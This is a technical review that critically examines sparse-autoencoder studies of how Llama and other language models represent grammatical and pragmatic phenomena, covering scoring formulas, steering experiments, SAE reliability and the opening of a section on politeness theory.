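PS = P(on with the phenomenon | off without it)

PN = P(off without the phenomenon | on with it)

PS is the probability of sufficiency. Among the pairs where the latent is off in the counterpart, it is the share where the phenomenon turns the latent on. PN, the probability of necessity, starts from the pairs where the latent is on in the sentence with the phenomenon, and is the share where removing the phenomenon turns it off. Their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low, is called feature representation confidence:

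FRC = 2 × PS × PN / (PS + PN)

Suppose a latent behaves as follows in 50 pairs.

| | Off without the phenomenon | On without the phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| On with the phenomenon | 36 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Off with the phenomenon | 9 pairs | 1 pair |

PS is 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.8, PN is 36 / (36 + 4) = 0.9, and FRC is about 0.85. Neither formula includes the one pair in which the latent is on only without the phenomenon, so FRC can be high even when the latent is on more often without the phenomenon than with it. If the four counts were 18, 2, 0 and 30, PS would be 1, PN 0.9 and FRC 0.95, but the latent would be on in 20 of the sentences with the phenomenon and 32 of those without it.

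"Sufficiency" and "necessity" here describe how the text affects the latent. A high FRC, like high probe accuracy, means the latent detects the phenomenon, not that the latent affects what the model writes.

The rule for deciding when a latent is on is also flawed. It counts a latent as on if its activation is at least its median over the full corpus. A sentence of 15 tokens can activate at most 15 × 128 = 1,920 latents, less than 1% of the dictionary, so most latents are inactive in most sentences and have a median of zero. An activation of zero meets that threshold, so under the published rule these latents are on in every sentence. Their PN would be zero, and their PS would be undefined because they are never off. Since the published scores are sensible, the group presumably counted a latent as on only when its activation was above zero, which would make weak activations count as much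 as strong ones.

The average FRC of the selected latents was highest for syntax in both languages.

| Level | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Syntax | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Semantics | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Pragmatics | 0.79 | 0.70 |

These averages are somewhat inflated, because the group chose the best latents from a huge dictionary and scored them on the same 50 pairs. A further test with 80 sentences per condition is more convincing. The past-tense latent was active in all 80 past-tense sentences and in none of the 320 with "-er", "-ing", "-less" or "-ness" instead. A latent for contrast ("but", "yet") was active in 76 of its 80 sentences and in none that expressed cause, sequence, condition or a parallel. A latent for intransitive verbs, which take no object, was active in 74 of 80 and in none of the comparison sentences. However, the zeros depend on choosing the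 comparison sentences carefully. One set contained modal verbs, and an ordinary modal sentence such as "She can swim" also contains an intransitive verb.

### GPT-4o's choice of latents

For each layer, the survey gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the ten latents with the highest FRC and the tokens that activated them. It used GPT-4o's labels to select the latents that represented the phenomenon. Three linguists then reviewed 290 of these candidates.

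| | GPT-4o accepted | GPT-4o rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Linguists accepted | 120 | 1 |
| Linguists rejected | 10 | 159 |

The linguists and GPT-4o agreed on 279 of the 290 latents, or 96%. Jing and colleagues describe the linguists as more lenient, but the linguists accepted fewer latents than GPT-4o did, 121 against 130. Both rejected 159, over half of the sample. Many latents with a high FRC therefore respond to something other than the phenomenon, and the later filter matters as much as the score.

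The agreement is surprising because GPT-4o's instructions name the phenomenon to look for and include worked examples in which every latent is accepted. In one example, a latent active on "The" and "cat" is described as marking the passive. In another, a latent active on "runs" is described as highlighting adverbial suffixes, although "runs" has none.

The ranking method also strongly affects which latents researchers examine. The researchers compared several methods at layer 26, using latents they had already identified for politeness, simile and metaphor. When they ranked latents by total activation, the politeness latent came 115th and the other two ranked below 1,000th. When they ranked them by the share of sentences that activated them, and excluded 42 latents that activate on almost any text, the politeness latent came 6th, the simile latent 13th and the metaphor latent 50th.

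### Turning latents up and down

To test whether the latents affect the model's output, the researchers set a latent's activation to 10 (enhancement) or to 0 (ablation) while Llama generated text. GPT-4o then judged whether the phenomenon was more prominent in this text or in text generated without the change. Enhancement counted as successful if the phenomenon became more prominent, and ablation if it became less so. As a control, the researchers did the same with random latents from the same layer.

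With T for the success rate of the chosen latent and R for that of random latents, the two effects are

E(enhance) = (T − R) / (1 − R)

E(ablate) = (T − R) / T

and their harmonic mean is called feature intervention confidence, or FIC. For politeness, enhancement succeeded in 60% of trials, against 32% for random latents, so its effect is 0.28 / 0.68 = 0.412. Ablation succeeded in 44%, against 20%, so its effect is 0.24 / 0.44 = 0.545. The FIC is then

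2 × 0.412 × 0.545 / (0.412 + 0.545) = 0.469

which the paper gives as 46.9. The rates in the table are percentages, with the chosen latent before the random ones.

| Phenomenon | Layer | Enhancement | Ablation | FIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 31 | 60 / 32 | 44 / 20 | 46.9 |
| Linking verb | 18 | 52 / 24 | 48 / 40 | 22.9 |
| Causality | 22 | 32 / 20 | 40 / 36 | 12.0 |
| Past tense | 8 | 12 / 4 | 48 / 44 | 8.3 |
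| Simile | 26 | 72 / 52 | 48 / 52 | 6.9 |

Jing and colleagues write that they tested six phenomena and found clear causal effects for all six, but their table has only these five. An appendix mentions a result for metaphor, which could be the sixth phenomenon or a mistaken reference to simile.

The FIC formula can raise a score for an effect in the wrong direction, as it does for simile. Ablating the simile latent reduced similes less often than ablating random latents did, an effect of −0.083. In such cases the formula drops the minus sign and halves the value, which gives 0.042 and an FIC of 7.6, not the published 6.9. If ablation had made no difference, the FIC would have been zero. If ablating the simile latent had reduced similes only half as often as ablating random ones, at 26% against 52%, the FIC would have been 45.5, almost as high as for politeness.

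### How many trials?

The group reports 50 trials per phenomenon, with results averaged over three latents. But all 20 published rates are multiples of 4%, as 25 trials would produce. With 50 trials, about half of the rates should be odd multiples of 2%, and the chance that none of the 20 are is about one in a million. The paper also gives the number of random latents as 25 in one place and 50 in another.

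If each rate is based on 25 trials, enhancing the past-tense latent succeeded 3 times and enhancing random latents succeeded once. Ablating the past-tense latent succeeded 12 times, and ablating random latents succeeded 11 times. With 50 trials, the counts would be 6 and 2 for enhancement, and 24 and 22 for ablation. The differences could be due to chance with either number of trials.

For rates near 50%, a difference has to be about 28 percentage points with 25 trials, or 20 points with 50, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even assuming 50 trials, only politeness shows significant effects in both directions. Linking verbs show a significant effect for enhancement only, as does simile, though barely, and causality shows none. With 25 trials, the enhancement results for politeness and linking verbs are borderline, and everything else could be chance. The claim of clear causal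 effects for every phenomenon is therefore too strong. The experiments also cover only about 3% of the 145 phenomena. For the rest, the only evidence is that a latent responds to them.

### What the judge and the random latents add to the score

Setting a latent to zero changes nothing if its activation is already zero. Only 128 of roughly 250,000 latents are active on any token, so ablating a random latent will usually leave the model's hidden states unchanged. Yet GPT-4o, the judge, rated the phenomenon as less prominent after 20% to 52% of these ablations. Most of those ratings must come from ordinary variation between two generated texts or from biases in GPT-4o's judgments. Jing and colleagues suggest that the control results are skewed because interventions lower the quality of the text. That could explain the results for random enhancement, which does change the hidden states, but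 it can hardly explain the results for random ablation.

Politeness scores high largely because its control rate is low. Ablating random latents succeeded only 20% of the time, compared with an average of 43% for the other four phenomena. Ablating the politeness latents succeeded 44% of the time, which is lower than the rate for past tense, linking verbs or simile. With a control rate of 43%, the effect of ablation would have been 0.023 and the FIC for politeness would have been 4.3, the lowest in the table. The control rate may really be lower for politeness, since two short replies are often equally polite, but the 20% figure could rest on as few as five successes in 25 trials.

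GPT-4o's instructions define prominence broadly. For politeness, it must consider how well a text builds rapport and avoids giving offence, as well as how often it uses polite expressions. For causality, it must consider both the use of words like "because" and "therefore" and the depth of the reasoning. An extra "because" and a better explanation could receive the same verdict, so the causality score does not show which of them the latent produces. The score also does not test whether the latent distinguishes cause from effect.

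For past tense, GPT-4o was instructed to consider whether the verbs create a coherent sense of time. This criterion probably lowered the score, because enhancement damaged the text. When the researchers asked Llama for a story about itself, the enhanced version began with "I was asked for the story" and soon broke down into "I having me had a". It contains plenty of past-tense verbs but no coherent sense of time, so counting the verbs would have given a very different result. The unmodified reply, "I'm not a story, I'm a bot", has no past tense, so ablation had nothing to remove in this example.

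The damage probably occurs because the latents are set too high. In sentences with the relevant phenomenon, the latents selected for English morphology at layer 8 reached an average maximum activation of 0.35, so a setting of 10 is almost 30 times the usual maximum. For English pragmatics at layer 30, the average maximum was 2.03, so 10 is only about five times the usual maximum. Using 10 at every layer therefore favours phenomena whose latents come late in the model. Klerings and colleagues had to search for a suitable strength for each task and model.

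Differences in layer, strength and controls make it unsafe to rank phenomena by FIC. The high score for politeness and the low score for past tense are therefore little evidence for or against the expectation that tense has the simplest internal counterpart.

### Politeness in the last layer

The politeness latent is in layer 31, after which the model only rescales the hidden state and compares it with the output vectors. The latent can therefore affect the text only by making some tokens more probable and others less so. When a customer said he wanted to place an order, the unmodified model replied "May I have your phone number?" With the latent set to 10, it wrote "Can I please have your email address?", and with the latent set to 0, it wrote "OK, what is your name?"

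The enhanced reply contains "please", but "Can I please have" is no more polite than "May I have". One would expect this result from a latent that makes "please" more probable. The sentence pairs would also favour such a latent, because one of the published politeness pairs contrasts "Would you please sit down" with "Please sit down", and others remove the politeness marker. Earlier layers may well compute how polite the reply should be, and the latent's ordinary activation may reflect the result, but fixing the activation at 10 bypasses that computation.

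The other examples are mixed. When the linking-verb latent was enhanced, the model described an ideal room in two sentences, both with "should be". The unmodified model's description had one linking verb, and its short reply with the latent set to zero had none.

The simile examples are less convincing. The model with the enhanced latent wrote "It's an icy haze" when asked for a sentence about winter. Jing and colleagues count this as a simile, but it is a metaphor, because a simile makes an explicit comparison with a word such as "like" or "as". When asked for a simile about love, the model wrote "I feel like butterflies are in my stomach", which is closer. They also found that ablating the latent made the winter sentence plainer, and suggest that the latent contributes to vividness as well as to similes.

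A latent that recognises a phenomenon well may work poorly for producing it. FRC selects latents by their response to text that already contains the phenomenon. In later research on steering, Lingxu Ran, a co-author of LinguaLens, and colleagues found that whether a text contains a behaviour does not by itself explain whether it yields an effective steering direction. The strongest signals came from states in which the model was about to produce or continue the behaviour. Brinkmann and colleagues had suspected a similar gap between recognising and producing grammatical categories.

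### Changing several latents together

Jing and colleagues offer another explanation for the weak effects of ablation. If several latents represent one phenomenon, the others can compensate when one is ablated. They tested this at layer 26, where they had found four latents each for simile and politeness. They changed one to four of these latents at a time, with 200 enhancements and 200 ablations for each phenomenon.

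Changing more latents made enhancement succeed less often and ablation succeed more often. Changing random latents had the same effect, so the trend probably reflects damage to the text. After allowing for this effect, changing four latents worked hardly better than changing one. This is evidence against the four latents compensating for each other, although latents in other layers might still do so.

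Deng and colleagues found that removing two French latents together could do extra harm, but they measured how well the model predicted a fixed text, which can reveal small changes. GPT-4o instead compared two different texts of up to 100 tokens, so it could easily have missed a modest joint effect on similes or politeness.

### Four stages of processing

To see where the phenomena appear in Llama, the researchers ran 50 English sentences through it and recorded which of the identified latents were active at each layer. Some sentences came from classic texts, and they wrote the others themselves. For each layer, they picked the ten phenomena with the most frequent and strongest activations, and they grouped the layers into four stages.

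| Layers | Description | Some of the top phenomena |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Morphology and basic syntax | Past tense, plural, passive, anaphor |
| 3–8 | Complex syntax and early pragmatic cues | Relative clauses, ellipsis, cleft sentences, metaphor |
| 9–16 | Discourse and pragmatics | Tag questions, discourse markers, euphemism, politeness |
| 17–31 | Deep semantics and rhetoric | Personification, metaphor, euphemism, politeness |

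As in BERT, word-level grammar appears in earlier layers than sentence structure. Anaphor, the use of words like "it" to refer back to something, is already prominent in layers 0 to 2, while in BERT reference came last.

Another of the group's examples suggests a reason for the difference. In a sentence where a pronoun could refer to several things, the pronoun activated the latent for its referent, an apple, at layer 15 but not at layer 6. The early anaphor latents may respond to pronouns as a class of words, while the model identifies their referents much later. If so, the stages show when the model detects the form that signals a phenomenon, which can be well before it computes the meaning. The group saw a similar change with a metaphor that describes the sun as fire without naming the sun. At layer 6, only the latent for fire was active. At layer 15, that latent was weaker and a latent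 for the sun was also active. Both examples are single sentences, so they only illustrate a possible pattern.

The stages overlap. Metaphor is among the top ten phenomena in both layers 3–8 and layers 17–31, and politeness and euphemism are in the top ten in both of the last two stages. Whether a phenomenon reaches the top ten also depends on which sentences were chosen, since one that rarely occurs in the 50 sentences cannot activate its latents often.

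The group's own activation measurements fit the stages poorly. For each phenomenon, the group averaged the maximum activation of the selected latents in sentences containing it. The English results for three layers are as follows.

| Level | Layer 0 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.03 | 0.49 | 1.89 |
| Syntax | 0.12 | 0.68 | 2.59 |
| Semantics | 0.11 | 0.55 | 2.01 |
| Pragmatics | 0.13 | 0.52 | 2.03 |

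Morphology latents are the weakest of the four groups at layer 0, where they should be relatively strong if the early layers specialised in morphology. Activations for all four levels rise with depth, and syntax is strongest at layer 30, which is supposed to belong to the stage of meaning and rhetoric. The stages and these averages come from different sentences and combine frequency with strength in different ways, so they need not agree exactly. But the disagreement makes strict specialisation by layer unlikely, as does Li and Subramani's finding that a probe can decode English inflection at practically every layer.

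### Chinese and English

Jing and colleagues also compared the latents for 24 phenomena that exist in both languages. Two of the pairs belong to morphology, 11 to syntax, six to semantics and five to pragmatics. At each layer, they divided the number of latents common to both languages by the number of English latents:

overlap = shared latents / English latents

They report more overlap for semantics and pragmatics than for morphology and syntax, and more in the first 16 layers than in the last 16. The difference between layers agrees with what Andrylie and colleagues found in a smaller Llama model.

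The low overlap for morphology does not necessarily contradict Brinkmann and colleagues, who found that many languages share latents for number, gender and tense. Two pairs of phenomena are too few to represent the morphology of any language, and English and Chinese are a poor choice for this test. Chinese verbs have no tense endings, and Chinese nouns have no grammatical gender. The Chinese list does include a plural suffix, 们, but speakers use it mainly with pronouns and words for people, and the Chinese for "two books" has no plural marking. Latents for 们 and the English "-s" respond to different sets of words, so they could be separate even if the model shares one plural category between English and French.

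The two studies also selected latents differently. Jing and colleagues used pairs that often differ only in a suffix, which favours latents for that suffix. Brinkmann and colleagues used probes that read the whole sentence, where a plural can also affect the form of the verb, the article and the pronouns. The latents they found can therefore respond to plurality wherever a language expresses it.

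The two studies also calculate overlap differently. Suppose English has four latents for a phenomenon, Chinese has ten, and three of them are the same. Jing and colleagues divide by the English count, so they would report an overlap of 3 / 4 = 75%. Dividing by the Chinese count would give 30%. Brinkmann and colleagues divide by all the latents in either list, which would give 3 / 11 = 27%. The difference in overlap between morphology and pragmatics could therefore come partly from the number of latents that GPT-4o accepted for each English phenomenon.

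## How far sparse autoencoder results can be trusted

The number of latents that two languages share depends on the SAE as well as on the model. Training another SAE on Llama would leave the hidden states unchanged but could produce different latents, so a claim such as "this latent is past tense" might not hold for the new SAE. Since 2025, studies have tested how reliable SAEs are as research tools, mostly on small open models such as Pythia and Gemma 2, and several of the results cast doubt on equating a latent with a grammatical category.

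### Latents against simpler directions

An obvious alternative to a past-tense latent is the average hidden state of past-tense sentences minus the average of present-tense ones. This "difference in means" requires some labelled sentences but no SAE. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the automatic labels of existing SAE latents, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. For each concept they used 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without. The test texts included difficult cases, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

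The detection score in the table is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. For steering, a language model rated whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score combines these ratings and ranges from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
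| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (a light form of retraining) | not tested | 0.615 |

The low detection score of 0.695 is mostly due to poor labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to pick the best latent for each concept, detection rose to 0.917, so the dictionary usually contained a suitable latent under a different label. They acknowledge that the automatic labels are biased towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But counting words did almost as well as the better latents, which suggests that many of the concepts could be identified from the texts' vocabulary. A latent that detects past tense in such texts may only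 be responding to particular verbs.

Better detection did not lead to better steering. The latents chosen using the training texts steered slightly worse than those chosen by label, and the linear probe steered worse than both, although it was excellent at detection.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that SAEs steer much better with better labels. They took posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball", and measured the share of each post's tokens that activated a given latent. They paired latents with the tags that this share predicted best. They kept the 50 best pairs whose latents also scored well on a measure of effect on the output that Dana Arad and colleagues had proposed in 2025. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Choosing latents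 by their effect on the output helped only modestly, so most of the gain came from the labels.

The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the pairs in which latent and tag matched best, while the LoRA score comes from an unscreened sample of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, which suggests that the concepts were easier. A linguist can't select pairs this way, because she starts with a particular category, such as past tense, and has to use whatever latent the dictionary contains for it. The study shows that some latents steer well, but not that any particular category will have one that does.

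### Where the disagreements come from

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies to find out why their conclusions about SAEs differ. Often the studies had compared SAEs with different alternatives. One study of text classification reported that SAE latents did better than the hidden state of the last token. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study of probing, the advantage of latents pooled across a whole text shrank when the rival probe could also use the hidden states of all the tokens. If the task is to detect past tense in "She drove to the station and waited for her brother", a probe that uses a latent's highest activation anywhere in the sentence has an unfair advantage over one that uses only the hidden state at "brother". Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that both studies examined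 this kind of pooling, so it cannot explain the whole disagreement.

Whether a latent is useful also depends on the goal. One search system removes information about language from text vectors so that a search in English can find documents in Turkish, and a latent for French would interfere with that. The same latent would be useful on CLaS-Bench, a benchmark that tests methods for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. On CLaS-Bench, difference in means scored 84.5 when researchers applied it to hidden states and 42.3 when they applied it to SAE activations. The selected settings used different layers, however, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

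Results can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an F1 gain of 37.19 points with one prompt template and 2.96 with another for latents involved in judging sentiment in Gemma-2-2B.

They also distinguish four claims that papers often conflate: that an SAE has recovered a real structure, that a description of a latent is accurate, that the model uses the latent in its own computation, and that the latent is useful for some task. The AxBench results are evidence about accuracy and usefulness, but they don't show whether Gemma uses any of these latents when it generates text normally.

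They also do not test discovery. Difference in means requires someone to name a concept and collect examples. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked through latents and found separate plural directions for people and for objects in Pythia, which nobody would have asked for. Lamsiyah and colleagues, though, recommend starting with a supervised probe or direction when a category already has a name and a set of labelled sentences.

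### Latents from a model that has learned nothing

An SAE can produce plausible latents even from a model with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that when Thomas Heap and colleagues made this comparison, the average interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models in several settings. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. (Another group randomised parts of the SAE instead, which tests whether training the SAE contributes anything.)

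A random network still gives each token its own input vector and passes information about it to later layers, which is why Hewitt and Liang could predict parts of speech from random layers. Suppose the vocabulary splits rare verbs into a stem and "ed". An SAE could learn a latent for the token "ed" even if the network had never been trained, and nearly all the examples that activate it would be verbs like "jumped". Anyone who labelled the latent from those examples would probably write "past tense".

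Irregular verbs are more informative. If the random model's input vectors are also random, the vectors for "ed", "went" and "drove" have nothing in common, so no direction should stand out for all three. A single latent that covers all three in the trained model would therefore be hard to explain without learning. But a search through tens of thousands of latents can turn up a few matches by chance, so researchers should run the same search on the random model and compare the best latent from each.

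### Retraining the SAE

An SAE starts training from random numbers set by a seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data with different seeds and got substantially different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. They trained SAEs on hidden states from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

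To compare two SAEs, they paired the latents one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the directions the encoder reads and once using the directions the decoder writes. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were above 0.7. The table gives the proportion of shared latents for two SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a TopK design that fixes the number of active latents across a batch of tokens rather than for each token.

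| Design | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |

The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the hidden states almost as well as the reference SAE, so good reconstruction does not show that another SAE would contain the same latents. At 5 million tokens, both pairings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but partners can be poor matches. In one published ReLU example, a latent for the word "average" had a partner that responded to mathematical formatting.

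In the best-matching example, both SAEs had a grammatical latent for comparative adjectives and adverbs, often followed by "than". But this is only one example, and the study did not test whether grammatical latents are generally more stable than others. The overlap may also overstate how stable latents are. In two of the three published pairs, the latents have the same number in both SAEs (1507 in one case), which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. SAEs with different seeds might share fewer latents.

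Other work suggests that the instability is less serious than it looks. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Michael Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by the latents of different SAEs are similar, even across language models. Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. They also found that these latents cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds.

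SAEs trained with different seeds can span the same space with different latents. As a toy example, suppose one SAE describes part of a hidden state with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). For the state (3, 4), the activations are 3 and 4 in the first SAE and 5 and 0 in the second, and both reconstruct the state exactly. Yet the best one-to-one pairing of their latents has cosine similarities of only 0.6, so neither latent would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. If past tense lay somewhere in this plane, the claim that the model represents it in these two dimensions would hold under either seed, but the claim that latent 1 represents past tense would not.

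More data may not settle which description is right. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge on the same latents if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best set of latents. If two sets are equally good, more data doesn't favor either. The sparsity setting can also matter. In an experiment on artificial data with 128 known directions, which Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the directions with 20 active latents per input but only 23.4% with 50.

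### A plural latent that misses "children"

Splitting occurs when an SAE divides one category among several latents. Pythia's several plural latents may be an example. Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general latent fails to activate on certain words because a narrower latent represents the category for those words instead.

David Chanin and colleagues described both problems. In the invented example of absorption below, the three entries of each hidden state stand for plural, child and cat.

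| Word | Hidden state | "Plural" latent | "Children" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| cats | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| child | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| children | (2, 2, 0) | 0 | 2.8 |

The SAE could reconstruct "children" from a plural latent and a child latent, each with an activation of 2, for a total of 4. But a single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives the same reconstruction with an activation of only 2.8, so a penalty on activations favours the single latent. The plural latent then has to stay off for "children", which its encoder can achieve by subtracting the second entry of the state from the first. This gap in the plural latent lowers the training loss, even though the model marks "cats" and "children" as plural in exactly the same way.

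A linguist who tested the plural latent on regular nouns would find no errors. If she then tried "children", she might conclude that the model represents irregular plurals differently, when only the SAE does. Setting the latent to zero would also leave "children" plural, so she might wrongly infer that the model doesn't use number there. A linear probe on the hidden states would reveal the mistake because it could read the first entry directly.

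Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more data did not consistently reduce absorption. The Matryoshka SAE, a design meant to reduce it, trains small dictionaries inside larger ones, so that the small ones have to learn general latents while the additional latents in the larger ones can specialise.

### One label for several latents

Researchers usually label a latent by showing a language model the texts that activate it most. The label "past-tense verbs" might then fit three different latents, one for verb forms, one for the word "was" and one for storytelling, because all three are active in novels. A 2026 test for this problem, which its author calls descriptive collision, checks whether an explanation written for one latent also fits unrelated latents. The "past" latents of Tumurchuluun and colleagues at layer 15 had a similar problem, because they also counted as future latents.

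To tell such latents apart, Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for texts on which a rival description would predict activation incorrectly. "The novel is about a woman driven from her home" contains a participle but no past tense, and "We put the car away last night" is in the past tense but has no past-tense ending. A label that predicts the latent's activation on both kinds of sentence is more informative than one that fits its twenty strongest examples.

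Labels based on the texts that activate a latent also omit its effect on the model's output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each latent's output direction with the model's output vectors to find which tokens the latent makes more probable. They counted a latent as coherent if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 passed. That share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, but they also checked the effect by setting latents to zero. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, zeroing a coherent latent changed the score of the predicted token more than zeroing an equally strong latent that had failed the test.

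In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents passed this test in the early layers, but over half did in the last layer. An early latent that detects past-tense verbs may therefore have no direct effect on the choice of past-tense words. Latents in the last layer often simply promote a cluster of related tokens, as the politeness latent of Jing and colleagues may do with "please".

### Using the order of the words

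A standard SAE processes each hidden state separately, ignoring the order of the tokens. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) attribute the many latents that respond to trivia, such as "The" at the start of a sentence, to this design. They reason that the topic of a text changes slowly while its syntax changes from word to word. They therefore reserve 20% of their SAE's latents for "high-level" information and train these latents to have similar activations from one token to the next.

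For each text i in a batch, the main part of the added loss is

loss = −log [exp(s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)) / (exp(s(zᵢ, z′₁)) + exp(s(zᵢ, z′₂)) + …)]

where zᵢ holds the high-level activations at one token of the text, z′ᵢ holds those at the token before, and s is cosine similarity. The sum runs over all the texts in the batch. With two texts, the loss is 0.31 if each token matches its own predecessor perfectly and has a similarity of 0 with the other text's. If the latents were constant everywhere, it would be 0.69, so the SAE cannot succeed by never changing its activations.

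Bhalla and colleagues used exam questions to test whether probes on the latents could identify a token's part of speech, the question it came from and that question's subject area. On Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, their SAE did better than standard ones on subject and question, with little or no loss on part of speech. The trade-off depends on how far apart the compared tokens are. When they compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, probe accuracy on Pythia rose by 11 points for the question and fell by 10 for part of speech.

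Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, object that this design decides in advance which latents will be slow. Theirs learns how long each latent should last:

h(t) = λ × h(t−1) + (1 − λ) × a(t)

Here a(t) is the latent's ordinary activation at token t, h(t) is the running value that the decoder uses, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the SAE learns for each latent. If a latent has an activation of 8 at one token and 0 afterwards, λ = 0.5 gives running values of 4, 2 and 1, while λ = 0.9 gives 0.8, 0.72 and 0.65. With λ = 0.9, the running value starts lower but takes about seven tokens to halve.

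Most latents were fast. In the published examples, fast latents often respond to word parts or grammatical patterns, while slow ones respond to broad subjects. Without using subject labels, Luo and colleagues picked the slowest latents and predicted a passage's subject nearly as well as with latents chosen for that purpose. The slow latents activated more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions.

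They also retrained the earlier design. In Gemma, the high-level latents again changed more smoothly than the rest. In Pythia, they changed less smoothly, with an average change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the low-level latents. Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 for high-level latents and 0.17 for low-level ones. The separation may therefore depend on details of the training.

Neither study shows that duration separates syntax from meaning as linguists define them. Both test for meaning using the topic of a text, which leaves out most of semantics. Grammar also isn't always local. In "The keys to the old cabinet in the hall are missing", "are" has to agree with "keys", eight words earlier, and Solinsky and Pakhomov found a plural-verb latent that stayed active throughout such a clause. A novel can stay in the past tense for hundreds of pages, so a past-tense latent could well change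 slowly. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose varying topic, repeated words and breaks in the discourse independently to see which of them these latents follow.

### Testing a past-tense latent

Suppose a latent in Llama is active on past-tense verbs. A convincing test begins with constructions that were not used to select it. If the search used statements with regular verbs, the test should include irregular verbs, questions, and past forms that refer to the future. If the latent does not activate on "went", a probe on the same hidden states can show whether the model also lacks the category there or only the SAE does.

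Researchers should also compare the past-tense latent with a supervised baseline, such as the difference in means, built from the same labelled sentences and tested at the same layers over an equally wide range of steering strengths. If the baseline detects and steers past tense better, the latent may still have been a useful discovery, but there is little reason to call it the model's past-tense direction.

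The random-model control should repeat the whole procedure, from training the SAE to selecting the best latent, on a copy of Llama with random weights. Jing and colleagues instead compared their selected latent with random latents from the same SAE. Those latents all come from the trained model, so the comparison can't show whether the procedure would find a similar latent in an untrained one.

A final check is to retrain the SAE with a different seed and look for the latent again. If no single new latent matches it, a few of them together may still span its direction, and the claim should then be about the small subspace they span. If they don't, the latent may reflect one training run of the SAE more than it reflects Llama.

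## Politeness and implied meaning

Politeness depends on who is speaking to whom, whereas a linguist can label "drove" as past tense without knowing who said it. "Could you close the window?" is courteous when said to a stranger on a train, but it is a warning when said by a parent who has already asked three times.

### Face and the cost of a request

Most research on politeness builds on a theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1987. Its central idea is face, the public image that people want others to respect. Requests and criticism threaten the hearer's face, so speakers soften them. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) uses the theory's distinction between positive and negative politeness. Positive politeness affirms the hearer, as in "Great draft! Shall we tighten the ending?" Negative politeness makes a request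 less of an imposition, as in "I was wondering whether you might look at the ending again."

In the theory, the amount of softening a request needs is a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the request imposes. *Improvising Linguistic Style*, a 1997 paper on computer-generated characters, gives an example in which Laszlo makes a request of Emil with D = 4, P = 0 and R = 45. The total of 49 is low enough for a plain imperative. If Emil were Laszlo's employer, P would be higher and the same imperative might be rude. Because D and P describe the people rather than the sentence, a model would have to infer them from context.

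A single internal direction from rude to polite could not account for how models use politeness, because it would not distinguish a compliment from a hedge. Zhao and Hawkins asked people and models to comment on a performance when the speaker's goal was to be informative, kind or both. When the performance was bad and the speaker had both goals, people and the best-fitting open model preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad". When the goal was only to inform, people often chose "was bad", but models sometimes still softened the verdict. In free writing, evaluators preferred the models' comments to people's 66% of the time, even though the models relied too much on negative politeness, such as hedging, where people would build rapport.

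### Saying one thing and meaning another

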